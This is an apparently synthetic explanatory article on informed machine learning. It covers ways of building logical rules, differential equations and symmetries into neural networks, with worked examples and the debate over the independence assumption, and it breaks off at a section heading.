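# Informed machine learning: what background knowledge does for data needs, rule compliance and robustness

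## The idea of informed machine learning and its three claims

Informed machine learning is a family of methods for training neural networks and other statistical models on both a dataset and knowledge that people expressed formally before training began. That knowledge may be a law of physics, a logical rule, a symmetry or the output of a simulation. Scientists and engineers use these methods mostly where measurements are expensive and there is plenty of theory, such as in climate modelling, materials science and robotics. Advocates promise that the added knowledge reduces the labelled data a model needs, keeps its outputs within stated rules and makes it more robust when conditions change.

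### How a neural network learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Given an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, it computes an output, such as a probability for each of several animals. Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, the most common arrangement, people supply examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct output, or label. A loss function l turns each error into a number that grows with the size of the error. For a network f and a dataset D, the average loss is

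$$R_D(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} l(f(x), y)$$

and the training algorithm changes the weights in many small steps, each of which should lower that average.

The layout of a network determines which functions it can produce by changing its weights. Learning theorists call these functions the hypothesis set, and they call the one that training arrives at the final hypothesis. A small hypothesis set may contain no good function, but a very large one contains many functions that fit the training examples perfectly and disagree on other inputs, so the examples alone are not enough to choose between them. Sagel, Sahu and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Knowledge as Invariance* with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. They point out that without some further assumption, there is no reason to expect a network to continue it as a person would.

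A network can fit its training examples by memorising them, so developers test it on data they kept out of training. These test data usually come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same kinds of situation in the same proportions, so the test can miss failures that appear when the situation changes. Sagel and colleagues give the example of a network that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the network can score well by classifying the background. More photographs of the same kind will not expose the mistake, but a photograph of a cow on a beach will. Such a difference between training data and later data is called distribution shift, and the later data are called out-of-distribution.

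### Definition and taxonomy

In *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey from the Fraunhofer Center for Machine Learning in Germany, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues define the field as "learning from a hybrid information source that consists of data and prior knowledge". They also require the prior knowledge to come from an independent source, have a formal representation, and enter the machine learning pipeline explicitly.

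These conditions exclude models in which human knowledge is too mixed up with the design to be examined separately. All machine learning uses some human knowledge, if only in the labels and the choice of measurements. In an earlier text of the survey, von Rueden and colleagues also exclude models that learn from simulated data alone, because these have one source instead of two. The conditions similarly exclude ordinary active learning, in which an algorithm requests labels from a person, because the person supplies only labels.

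The boundary is less strict than the definition suggests, since the survey lists human feedback as a form of knowledge even though it is often barely formalised. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (2025) uses a looser definition, under which prior knowledge is any representation outside the dataset that limits the hypothesis set. This definition has the merit of including a mechanism, because it implies that knowledge rules out candidate functions that the data alone would allow.

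Von Rueden and colleagues sort the methods by the source of the knowledge, the form in which people write it down, and the point where it enters the pipeline. The sources they list are science, expert experience and "world knowledge", the everyday facts that almost everyone has. They distinguish eight forms, shown below with an example and a common point of entry for each.

| Form of knowledge | Example | Typical source | Common entry point |
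|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic equations and inequalities | Deeper water in a lake is at least as dense as the water above it | Science | Learning algorithm |
| Differential equations | The heat equation, which relates change in temperature over time to its variation in space | Science | Learning algorithm |
| Simulation results | Artificial street scenes in chosen weather and light | Science | Training data |
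| Spatial invariances | An object keeps its class when the image rotates | World knowledge | Hypothesis set |
| Logic rules | An animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird | World knowledge | Hypothesis set |
| Knowledge graphs | A network of linked facts such as "man wears shirt" | World knowledge | Hypothesis set |
| Probabilistic relations | A driver's age is related to aversion to risk | Expert experience | Hypothesis set or learning algorithm |
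| Human feedback | A user corrects the outline of an object with brush strokes | Expert experience | Learning algorithm |

A network that predicts the temperature of a lake at different depths illustrates the four entry points. Temperature determines the density of the water, so the density rule in the first row of the table restricts which temperature profiles are possible. A developer can run a physical simulation of the lake and add its results to the training data. The developer can also design the network so that its hypothesis set contains only profiles in which density never falls with depth. A third option is to change the learning algorithm by adding a penalty to the loss whenever a predicted profile breaks the rule. Finally, the developer can leave training unchanged and check the final hypothesis, discarding or flagging any physically impossible prediction.

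These choices differ in whether they guarantee that the output follows the rule. The penalty creates a soft constraint, which pushes the weights towards following the rule during training but can't ensure that the network's output will do so on a new day at a new lake. The restricted design creates a hard constraint, because the model can only produce outputs that satisfy it. A final check also creates a hard constraint if it blocks or replaces all predictions that break the rule, but not if it only flags them.

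### Older roots and neighbouring fields

The practice is much older than the name. Since the 1950s, weather forecasters have combined physical equations with measurements, an approach now called data assimilation. The equations predict how the weather will develop from an estimate of its current state, and observations correct the prediction. Von Rueden and colleagues count this as a well-established variant of informed machine learning, and forecasters run some of its algorithms every day.

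Neural networks built from rules go back to 1989, when Shavlik and Towell introduced the knowledge-based artificial neural network. According to *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022), the method turned the supporting facts of a rule set into input units, the intermediate conclusions into hidden units and the final conclusions into output units. It then added extra units, slightly perturbed all the weights and trained the network on examples. Rules were easy to find because people still wrote many classifiers by hand. The method could not handle circular rules, a limit that a later system removed at the end of the 1990s.

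By the late 2010s, similar ideas went by the names physics-guided neural networks, theory-guided data science and semantic-based regularisation. The 2019 survey grouped them under one heading, and von Rueden and colleagues published the journal version in 2023. *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026) still uses the survey's three questions to organise a comparison of models for a generator connected to a power grid.

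Informed machine learning overlaps with neurosymbolic AI and physics-informed learning. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logical reasoning. Authors disagree about which field contains the other, though the disagreement matters little. Schulz and Bauckhage (2025), in *Informed Machine Learning*, a book of industrial applications, treat neurosymbolic learning as a special case of informed machine learning, while *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (2024) classes informed machine learning as a sub-field of neurosymbolic AI. Physics-informed learning is the part of informed machine learning that works with scientific laws. Its best-known method, as *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) describes it, penalises a network for the residual of a differential equation, which is the amount by which the network's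 output fails to satisfy the equation. The method requires knowing the form of the equation beforehand.

Sagel and colleagues are sceptical of the whole approach. They think informed methods rely on standard networks being versatile enough to adapt once given the right facts, which they doubt. They would rather build models that acquire adaptable knowledge themselves. Their objection applies most directly to robustness, since experts can only formalise the changes in conditions that they have thought of.

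### Three claims that could turn out false

Schulz and Bauckhage write that informed machine learning reduces the need for data and often yields smaller and more robust models. Bauckhage, Schulz and von Rüden (2025), in *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the same book, say that it can help to ensure conformity with regulations or safety demands. A claim that something "can help" is nearly impossible to refute, so the claims need to be stated more precisely. Each one compares the informed model with a baseline, usually the same model trained on the same data without the added knowledge.

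The claim about data is that an informed model reaches a given test accuracy with fewer labels than the baseline, or with weaker labels, meaning partial or indirect ones. For example, a network might be trained on pairs of handwritten digit images labelled only with their sum, with the rules of addition relating the sum to the digits. Training with few, partial or indirect labels is called incomplete supervision. The claim is false for a task if the baseline does equally well with the same number of labels. If the goal in the example is to recognize the digits, the claim also fails when the network gets the sums right but the digits wrong.

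The compliance claim has a strong and a weak version, which the literature often does not distinguish. The strong version, compliance by design, is that no input can make the model produce an output that breaks the stated constraints, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak version is that the informed model has a lower violation rate than the baseline, where the violation rate is the share of predictions that break at least one constraint. Checking the weak version requires counting violations on test data, and the result may change with the data.

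Under either version, a model can follow the rules and still be inaccurate. Giunchiglia and colleagues give the example of three rules: sharks are fish, trout are fish, and no shark is a trout. A classifier that labels every photograph of a shark as "trout" and "fish" obeys all three. The rules can also be wrong. Butterflies fly and lay eggs, so a model that strictly obeyed the bird rule in the table above would have to label them as birds or predict that they don't fly or don't lay eggs. The rule may do no harm in a dataset without insects, but the value of guaranteed compliance is limited by the quality of the constraints.

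The robustness claim is that an informed model does better than the baseline when the test data differ from the training data. "Better" can mean higher accuracy on the shifted data or a smaller drop in accuracy from familiar to shifted data, and a model can achieve one without the other. If knowledge raises accuracy from 80% to 85% on familiar data and from 60% to 65% on shifted data, the informed model is more accurate after the shift, but both models lose 20 points. Sagel and colleagues add that there is no universally accepted measure of out-of-distribution ability, because the term means only that the new data don't follow the training distribution, without specifying how they differ. A claim of robustness therefore has to name the shift, since otherwise a failure on one kind of shifted data can always be answered with a success on another.

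### Measuring the gains

Published studies have tended to report whatever measure suited their method. Von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage proposed a common catalogue of measures in *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?* (2023). The three central measures are accuracy on test data from the training distribution, robustness (measured as accuracy on out-of-distribution data) and conformity with the knowledge. They evaluate each one across a range of training-set sizes, because knowledge that helps a lot with 50 examples may add nothing with 50,000.

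To condense a whole range into one number, they take the area under the curve of performance p against training-set size n:

$$PD = \int_{n_{min}}^{n_{max}} p(n)\,dn$$

Dividing by the largest possible area puts the result between 0 and 1. For example, a team could train two networks to recognise traffic signs, one from photographs alone and one that also uses the signs' official templates.

| Training photographs | Accuracy without templates | Accuracy with templates |
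|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 80% |
| 300 | 80% | 88% |
| 500 | 90% | 90% |

If straight lines join the points, the area under the curve is 0.70 × 200 + 0.85 × 200 = 310 for the first network and 0.84 × 200 + 0.89 × 200 = 346 for the second. A perfect network would score 1 × 400 = 400. Dividing by 400 gives normalised areas of 0.775 and 0.865, so the templates raise the normalised area by 0.09.

The catalogue lists three other figures alongside the area. In this example, the gain is zero at the largest training size and 20 percentage points at the smallest, and the informed network needs 100 photographs to reach 80% accuracy, while the other needs 300. A paper that reported only one of these could make the templates look useless or indispensable, depending on the figure.

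The area is less selective, but it depends on the range. If the team extended the experiment to 2,500 photographs and both networks stayed at 90%, the normalised gain would shrink from 0.09 to 0.015, even though the templates had not changed. The total can also be positive even when the knowledge does harm along part of the curve, so the number is best read next to the curve.

The catalogue treats conformity as a performance score that can rise or fall. This fits the weak version of the compliance claim but cannot establish the strong one, because a model that breaks no rule on 10,000 test inputs may break one on the next. In the toy experiment that accompanies the catalogue, conformity means accuracy on samples generated from the knowledge, not a violation rate.

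### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem can establish compliance for every possible input, or a saving in data for every problem that meets its assumptions. No number of test runs can do that, but a real problem may not meet the assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers train the model with and without the knowledge and hold the rest fixed, so they can attribute a gain to the knowledge. That result holds only for the tasks and data sizes tried and the baseline chosen, and a weak baseline makes almost any knowledge look valuable. Systems in use provide evidence that a method works under real inputs, costs and deadlines, but their operators seldom run a second copy without the knowledge, so it often remains unclear why the system succeeded. Literature reviews can show how often researchers report a benefit and under what conditions, but they reflect any biases in the papers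 they cover, including any tendency to leave failed attempts unpublished.

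## Training and correcting a network with logical rules

A logical rule states which combinations of labels are possible. For example, no object in a street scene is both a car and a pedestrian. A network might give each object separate probabilities of being a car and of being a pedestrian. Ordinary training scores each label separately, so it does not stop the network from predicting both for the same object.

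Suppose that for one object the network gives "car" 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.7. The usual procedure, thresholding, outputs every label with a probability above 0.5, so it outputs both labels and breaks the rule. If the two labels are independent, the probability of each combination is a product:

| Combination | Calculation | Probability | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.42 | No |
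| Car only | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian only | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 | Yes |

The probabilities of the permitted combinations add up to 0.58, which is the probability the network assigns to the rule being satisfied. Most methods for using logical rules start from this number, but they use it at different points, which affects how well the network complies with the rules.

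| Method | Needs the rule in training? | Guarantees compliance? | Can the rule change afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss | Yes | No | Only by retraining |
| Conditioning in training and prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes, but accuracy may suffer without retraining |
| Conditioning or repair at prediction only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning through a reasoning program | Yes | Only for answers derived from the predicted concepts | Yes, if the network learned the right concepts |

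### A penalty in the loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn the probability of the rule into a penalty. For a rule α and predicted probabilities p, their semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$L^s(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{y \models \alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,y_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,y_i=0} (1-p_i)$$

where the sum runs over every combination of labels y that satisfies the rule. For the street object it is −log 0.58 = 0.545. It falls to zero when the network gives no probability to the forbidden combination. The developer multiplies the penalty by a weight w and adds it to the ordinary loss.

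In the example, the penalty equals −log(1 − p(car) × p(pedestrian)). It grows at a rate of 0.7/0.58 = 1.21 as the probability of "car" rises, and at 0.6/0.58 = 1.03 as the probability of "pedestrian" rises. Training therefore lowers both probabilities, and lowers that of "car", the less likely label, slightly faster. Calculating the penalty doesn't require the correct label, so it can also be used to train the network on unlabelled images. If the rule is that exactly one class applies, the penalty pushes the network to give a single class a high probability on those images.

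Xu and colleagues derive the formula from a set of axioms and prove that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies them all. One axiom is that making a rule stricter never lowers the loss, so two wordings of the same rule always give the same loss.

Adding up the combinations one by one soon becomes impractical, since 20 labels have more than a million. Xu and colleagues instead translate the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications. "Not both" is equivalent to "either it is not a car, or it is a car and not a pedestrian". These two cases can't both hold, so a circuit can add their probabilities to get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. Adding the probabilities of "not a car" and "not a pedestrian" would give 0.7, because it counts "neither" twice. For some rules even the smallest circuit is too large to build.

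The penalty is a soft constraint, so the trained network can still output both labels. In Xu and colleagues' path-finding tests, the network still predicted some invalid paths. The developer also has to choose w beforehand. Seo, Arık and colleagues point out in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (2021) that the best weight may differ between situations, and that a penalty with a fixed weight can't adapt to new data without retraining.

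Their alternative, DeepCtrl, has one part of the network learn from the labels and another from the rule. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the balance, and the training loss is roughly

$$\alpha L_{rule} + (1-\alpha) L_{task}$$

with an extra factor to bring the two losses to the same scale. Training draws α at random again and again, so that the network learns to work with many values, and the user picks one at prediction time. In one of their examples, a network predicts the motion of a double pendulum with friction, whose energy can only fall. Raising α makes the predictions obey this rule more often. The user can change only the strength of the rule in this way. A different rule requires retraining, and even the highest setting doesn't guarantee compliance.

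### Penalties from fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic replaces "true" and "false" with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes in full the method of the same name, which uses fuzzy logic to turn a set of rules into a training loss. A neural network computes the degree of truth of a statement such as "x is a car". Arithmetic operations replace words such as "and" and "not", so a training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects the truth of a rule.

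There is more than one way to choose the arithmetic. *LTNtorch* (2024), which describes a software version of the method, lists three options. With "not a" calculated as 1 − a, they give different results for the street object:

| Fuzzy logic | Value of "a and b" | Truth of "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| Product | a × b | 0.58 |
| Gödel | The smaller of a and b | 0.40 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.70 |

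The choice also affects what the network learns. The Gödel version lowers only "car", the smaller value. The Łukasiewicz version counts the rule as completely true once the two values add up to 1 or less, so a network that gives both labels 0.5 receives no penalty. According to *NeuPSL* (2022), Badreddine and colleagues recommend the product version.

The product version matches the probability of 0.58 here, but its value depends on how the developer writes the rule. Stating "not both" twice, joined by "and", doesn't change the meaning but lowers the value to 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34. The semantic loss would stay at 0.545. Xu and colleagues found a worse problem when they tried two fuzzy versions of the rule that exactly one class applies. One of them always had the value 1, whatever the network predicted, so the network could not learn from it.

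On the other hand, Logic Tensor Networks can express rules about whole groups of objects, using "for all" and "there exists". If a statement has truth values u₁ to uₙ for n objects, *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the two formulas as

$$\forall:\; 1-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-u_i)^p\right)^{1/p} \qquad\qquad \exists:\; \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

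The number p, which is at least 1, determines how much the extreme cases count. If "not both" has truth 0.58, 0.9 and 1 for three objects, the truth of "for all" is their average, 0.83, when p = 1 and 0.75 when p = 2. As p grows, it approaches 0.58, the lowest of the three values. The training loss is 1 minus the combined truth of all the rules and, like the semantic loss, is a soft constraint.

### Conditioning in training and prediction

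Semantic conditioning removes the forbidden outputs and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, build this into a layer that replaces the last layer of a network:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)$$

Here q is the network's distribution over combinations of labels, and c is 1 if a combination satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the probability under q that the rule is satisfied, which is 0.58 in the example. The probability of "both" drops to zero, "car only" rises to 0.18/0.58 = 0.31, "pedestrian only" to 0.28/0.58 = 0.48 and "neither" to 0.12/0.58 = 0.21. The model outputs the most probable combination, "pedestrian only". The rule is a hard constraint because no input can make the model output both labels.

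Conditioning also changes what the network learns. The penalty method adds the semantic loss to the ordinary loss, while conditioning subtracts it. If the correct answer is "pedestrian only", the ordinary loss is −log 0.28 = 1.273, and subtracting the semantic loss of 0.545 gives −log(0.28/0.58) = 0.728. A network trained with conditioning is not penalized for assigning probability to forbidden combinations, because the layer removes them.

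This makes the network depend on the rule. Suppose it gives a pedestrian 0.99 for "pedestrian" and 0.88 for "car". After conditioning, "pedestrian only" has a probability of 0.92 and the loss is only 0.08, so training does little to correct the 0.88. If the developer later removes the rule, the same network will label the pedestrian as a car too. If the developer instead puts a new rule into the layer, the outputs will satisfy it, but the network learned its probabilities under the old one.

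Other layers give the same kind of guarantee for narrower sets of rules. AWX, a system described in the survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues, handles rules such as "sharks are fish" by predicting only the most specific labels and working out the broader ones from them. The survey also covers a more general constraint layer that accepts rules with several conditions, provided the developer can order the rules so that no label depends on its own negation.

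### Conditioning or repair at prediction only

A developer can also train the network in the ordinary way and apply the rule only when it makes a prediction. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* calls this semantic conditioning at inference. The model outputs

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \models \alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,y_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,y_i=0} (1-p_i)$$

which is the most probable combination that satisfies the rule. For the street object it is again "pedestrian only". There is no need to calculate 0.58, since comparing 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12 is enough. Finding the best permitted combination is often much easier than adding up all of them, so this method can work with rules that are too complicated for the other two.

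A correct rule can't make a correct prediction wrong. If the most probable combination of labels is the right one, it satisfies the rule, so it is also the most probable of the permitted combinations. With the same weights, the network therefore gets all the labels right at least as often with this method as without the rule. A network that had also used the rule in training would have different weights and might do better or worse.

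The developer can change the rule at any time without retraining the network. If a new rule requires every object to be either a car or a pedestrian, but not both, "neither" is also ruled out, and the probability of "pedestrian only" becomes 0.28/0.46 = 0.61. But the network learns nothing from the rule, so the rule can't make up for missing labels during training.

Repair starts from a finished output instead of the probabilities. If the output ŷ breaks the rule, a repair step replaces it with the nearest one that doesn't:

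$$y' = \arg\min_{y \models \alpha} d(y, \hat{y})$$

The result depends on the distance d. If d counts the labels that change, "car only" and "pedestrian only" are equally close to the forbidden output, and the repair step must break the tie. A better distance gives more weight to changes in confident labels. If removing a label adds the logarithm of its odds to the distance, then removing "car" adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and removing "pedestrian" adds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the repair step removes "car". If the labels are independent, repair with this distance always gives the same output as conditioning, except in ties. Repair is more practical when the developer can see only the model's outputs and not its probabilities.

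Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a decision layer that can handle a proposed output in several ways, including repairing or rejecting it. In systems that act, such as robots, such a layer is called a shield. A shield can also operate during training, when trial and error might do damage. Its guarantee depends on what the system perceives, so a shield that stops a car for pedestrians will not help if the network fails to detect one.

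### Learning through a reasoning program

The methods described so far apply rules to the network's output labels. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) places a reasoning program between the network and the final answer. The network predicts concepts, and the program derives the answer from them. Nobody has to label the concepts, because the error in the answer propagates back through the program to the network.

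DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities. A ProbLog program for a burglar alarm might state that a burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and that either sets off the alarm. To answer a question, ProbLog considers every combination of true and false facts, F, and adds up the probabilities of those in which the answer q holds:

$$P(q) = \sum_{F:\,q\text{ holds}}\;\prod_{f_i \in F} p_i \prod_{f_i \notin F}(1-p_i)$$

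In DeepProbLog some of these probabilities come from a neural network. For the digit-sum task, the network supplies the probability that an image shows each digit from 0 to 9, and a one-line rule defines the sum. The probability of an observed sum s is then

$$P(s) = \sum_{a+b=s} p_1(a)\,p_2(b)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the two images. Suppose the label says that the sum is 8. The network thinks that the first image is a 3 (0.6) or an 8 (0.4), and that the second is a 5 (0.7), a 0 (0.2) or a 6 (0.1). Two pairs add up to 8: 3 and 5, with probability 0.42, and 8 and 0, with probability 0.08. The total is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69.

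To reduce the loss, training has to raise P(8). Increasing the probability of a 3 in the first image raises P(8) at a rate of 0.7, the probability that the second image is a 5. Increasing the probability of an 8 there raises P(8) at a rate of only 0.2. DeepProbLog calculates these rates along with P(8). Each step of the calculation combines pairs of numbers, each a value and its rate of change, using the usual rules for differentiating sums and products. The network's ordinary training algorithm then uses the rates to work out how to change each weight.

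Comparing the digit classifier's probabilities with the same probabilities conditioned on the sum shows the effect on the classifier most clearly. Given a sum of 8, the pair 3 and 5 has a probability of 0.42/0.5 = 0.84, and the pair 8 and 0 has 0.16.

| Image | Digit | Network's probability | Probability given the sum | Training pushes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.60 | 0.84 | Up |
| First | 8 | 0.40 | 0.16 | Down |
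| Second | 5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | Up |
| Second | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | Down |
| Second | 6 | 0.10 | 0 | Down |

The strength of each push is the difference between the two columns of probabilities. The sum therefore provides uncertain labels for the digits, calculated from the network's current predictions. *EM-NeSy* (2026) makes this explicit by treating the digits as hidden variables and using their probabilities given the sum as training targets. Marra and colleagues note that the reasoning program then doesn't have to be differentiable, though people often assume it must be. When the probabilities are calculated exactly, the training signal is the same as DeepProbLog's.

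DeepProbLog can also learn numbers inside the program. In one of Manhaeve and colleagues' examples, a player flips two coins and draws a ball, and wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. The system receives pictures of the coins and is told only whether the player won. When it gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and red a probability of 0.5, the probability of winning is 0.96. The rate at which this changes is 0.4 with respect to the first coin's probability, 0.05 for the second coin's and 0.08 for the ball's. A win has little effect on the network's estimate for the second coin because the first coin probably showed heads, which is enough to win.

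The training loss is again the semantic loss. The rule for this example is "the digits add up to 8", and the next example has a different rule. DeepProbLog adds a richer language for writing rules. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that the semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, which works with a fixed list of true-or-false statements, while DeepProbLog can express general rules about objects and their relations.

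A developer can change the program after training and keep the digit classifier. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a system on sums of single-digit numbers, made a small change to the program and tested it on three-digit numbers. This works only if the classifier has learned to identify each digit correctly, and getting the sums right doesn't guarantee that.

The compliance guarantee also has a gap. If the system picks the most probable digits and adds them, the result always obeys the rules of addition, but it can differ from the most probable sum. Suppose the first image is a 1 (probability 0.4), a 2 (0.3) or a 3 (0.3), and the second is a 1 (0.4), a 2 (0.3) or a 0 (0.3). The most probable sum is 3, with probability 0.33, compared with 0.25 for a sum of 2. The most probable digits are 1 and 1, so a system that displayed both the digits and the sum would report that 1 + 1 = 3.

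### The independence assumption

All the calculations above multiply the probabilities of separate labels. This is correct only if the labels are independent given the input, meaning that once the network has seen the image, learning one label says nothing about another:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x)$$

The assumption lets a network with 20 labels output 20 probabilities instead of one for each of about a million combinations. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice, and *DPNL* (2026), a newer method for learning through a program, still makes it. It is often reasonable for two separate digit images, but for "car" and "pedestrian" on the same object it contradicts the rule unless the network is already certain about at least one of them.

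*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection. Its example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on, a rule of the same form as "not both car and pedestrian". With independent labels, the semantic loss reaches zero only if one of the two probabilities is exactly zero. A network shown a blurred shape should be able to conclude that it is either a car or a pedestrian, with equal probability, but not both. No pair of independent probabilities can express this; giving each label 0.5, for example, leaves a 0.25 probability of both. The penalty therefore pushes the network to rule out one label even when the image provides no evidence against that label.

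They prove that, whatever the rule, an independent model satisfies it with certainty only if the labels the model is already certain about are enough to guarantee it. They also show that the best solutions are often isolated from each other. If two digits must add up to 8, each of the nine possible pairs is a separate solution, and a network that has settled on the wrong pair has to pass through higher loss to reach the right one.

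One reply is that conditioning on the rule restores the missing dependence between labels. If two labels each have a probability of 0.5 and a rule forbids both being true, conditioning gives each of the other three combinations a probability of one third, which independent labels cannot express. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but argue that the semantic loss is applied to the probabilities before conditioning, so conditioning doesn't help when training minimises that loss. Their objection is therefore strongest against penalties and learning from indirect labels, and weaker against a layer that conditions in both training and prediction.

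Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute the earlier result instead to leaving out negative examples, which are pairs of lamp states that break the rule. They built the traffic light from images of handwritten digits, with a 1 for a lamp that is on and a 0 for one that is off, and labelled each pair only by whether it obeyed the rule. When the training data included negative examples, two independent networks learned to recognise both lamps almost perfectly. When the loss used only pairs that obeyed the rule, the networks predicted that both lamps were off every time.

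Their experiment shows that independence isn't always harmful, but the explanation covers only some uses of rules. No photograph shows an object that is both a car and a pedestrian, so a developer who adds this rule as a penalty has no negative examples to include. Faronius and Dos Martires give a better answer for this case: developers normally combine the penalty with labelled examples, whose labels can correct the bias.

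van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, respond that the digit version of the traffic light was too easy, because only one reading of the digits fits its labels. They used pairs of images of 0 and 1, with a label that states only whether the two digits differ. A network that swaps the digits, reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, gets all these labels right. In 20 runs with independent predictions, every network learned to predict the label, but 11 of them had swapped the digits. They were also confident in the swapped reading, although the data could not distinguish it from the correct one.

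A network with one output for each of the four possible pairs can represent this uncertainty, and theirs learned to give 0.5 to each of the two readings. But they trained it with a loss that rewards an even split, so the experiment doesn't show that such a network will represent uncertainty without that loss. Faronius and Dos Martires found that a network of this kind, trained with the more usual loss, tends to put most of the probability on one permitted combination. Dropping the independence assumption is therefore necessary in ambiguous cases like this one, but it isn't enough.

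The two sides also disagree about what the independence assumption limits. Faronius and Dos Martires point out that DeepProbLog can express any distribution even though its facts are independent. For example, a program could include a hidden coin flip that makes the object a car on heads and a pedestrian on tails, which makes the two labels depend on each other. Van Krieken and colleagues agree, but add that researchers usually test these systems with fixed programs without such additions. Marra and colleagues similarly argue that independence is a choice made in a particular model, so the objection applies only to models that assume it.

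Several models don't treat the labels as independent. In Ahmed and colleagues' layer, q can be a mixture of independent models, such as one that predicts "car only" and one that predicts "pedestrian only", each with a weight of 0.5. The number of models needed to cover every permitted combination can grow exponentially with the number of labels. NeuPSL scores each combination of labels as a whole.

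van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, keep the independent predictions but make them in several steps. The model starts with all the concepts hidden, predicts them independently, reveals some and then predicts the rest again, taking into account what it has revealed. For the blurred shape, it might reveal "car" as true half of the time and then lower the probability of "pedestrian" to zero. Each step can use the fast calculations that independence allows, while the final labels depend on each other. The price is that a prediction takes several passes through the network, and training has to rely on an approximation of the loss.

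## Building in equations, symmetries and simulations

Much scientific knowledge is about quantities that vary over space and time, which true-or-false rules describe poorly. Developers can instead put an equation into the loss or the output layer, build a symmetry into the network's weights, or turn the knowledge into extra training data.

### Differential equations in the loss

Take a thin metal rod that runs from x = 0 to x = π, with both ends held at temperature zero. Its temperature u at position x and time t follows the heat equation,

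$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \alpha \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

where α depends on the metal. The right-hand side measures how sharply the temperature profile bends, so a spot that is hotter than its surroundings cools down.

A physics-informed neural network takes x and t as inputs and outputs an estimate û of the temperature there. Software can differentiate the network with respect to its inputs, so it can calculate the residual of the equation at any point. The loss is

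$$L = \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i}\big(\hat u(x_i,0)-u_0(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{j}\big(\hat u(0,t_j)^2+\hat u(\pi,t_j)^2\big) + \frac{\lambda}{N_f}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial t}-\alpha\frac{\partial^2 \hat u}{\partial x^2}\right)^2_{(x_k,t_k)}$$

The first term compares the estimate with the starting temperatures u₀, and the second compares it with the conditions at the ends of the rod. The third is the squared residual at sampled points, called collocation points, weighted by λ. Training needs no temperature measurements from inside the rod after the start, but the developer can add a term for any that exist.

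Suppose α = 1 and the rod's initial temperature is sin x. The true solution is e⁻ᵗ sin x. If the network's current estimate û is e⁻²ᵗ sin x, it matches the initial temperature and the temperatures at the ends, so the first two terms are zero. But its rate of change is −2û and its second derivative in x is −û, which leaves a residual of −û. Training reduces the residual by slowing the estimated cooling. A temperature of zero everywhere would also have no residual, and only the first term penalizes it.

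The equation is a soft constraint here, because training balances its residual against the other loss terms and evaluates it only at the collocation points. *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) cites a proof that, for any finite set of points, infinitely many functions satisfy the equation at all of those points and almost nowhere else.

### Output layers that obey a linear law exactly

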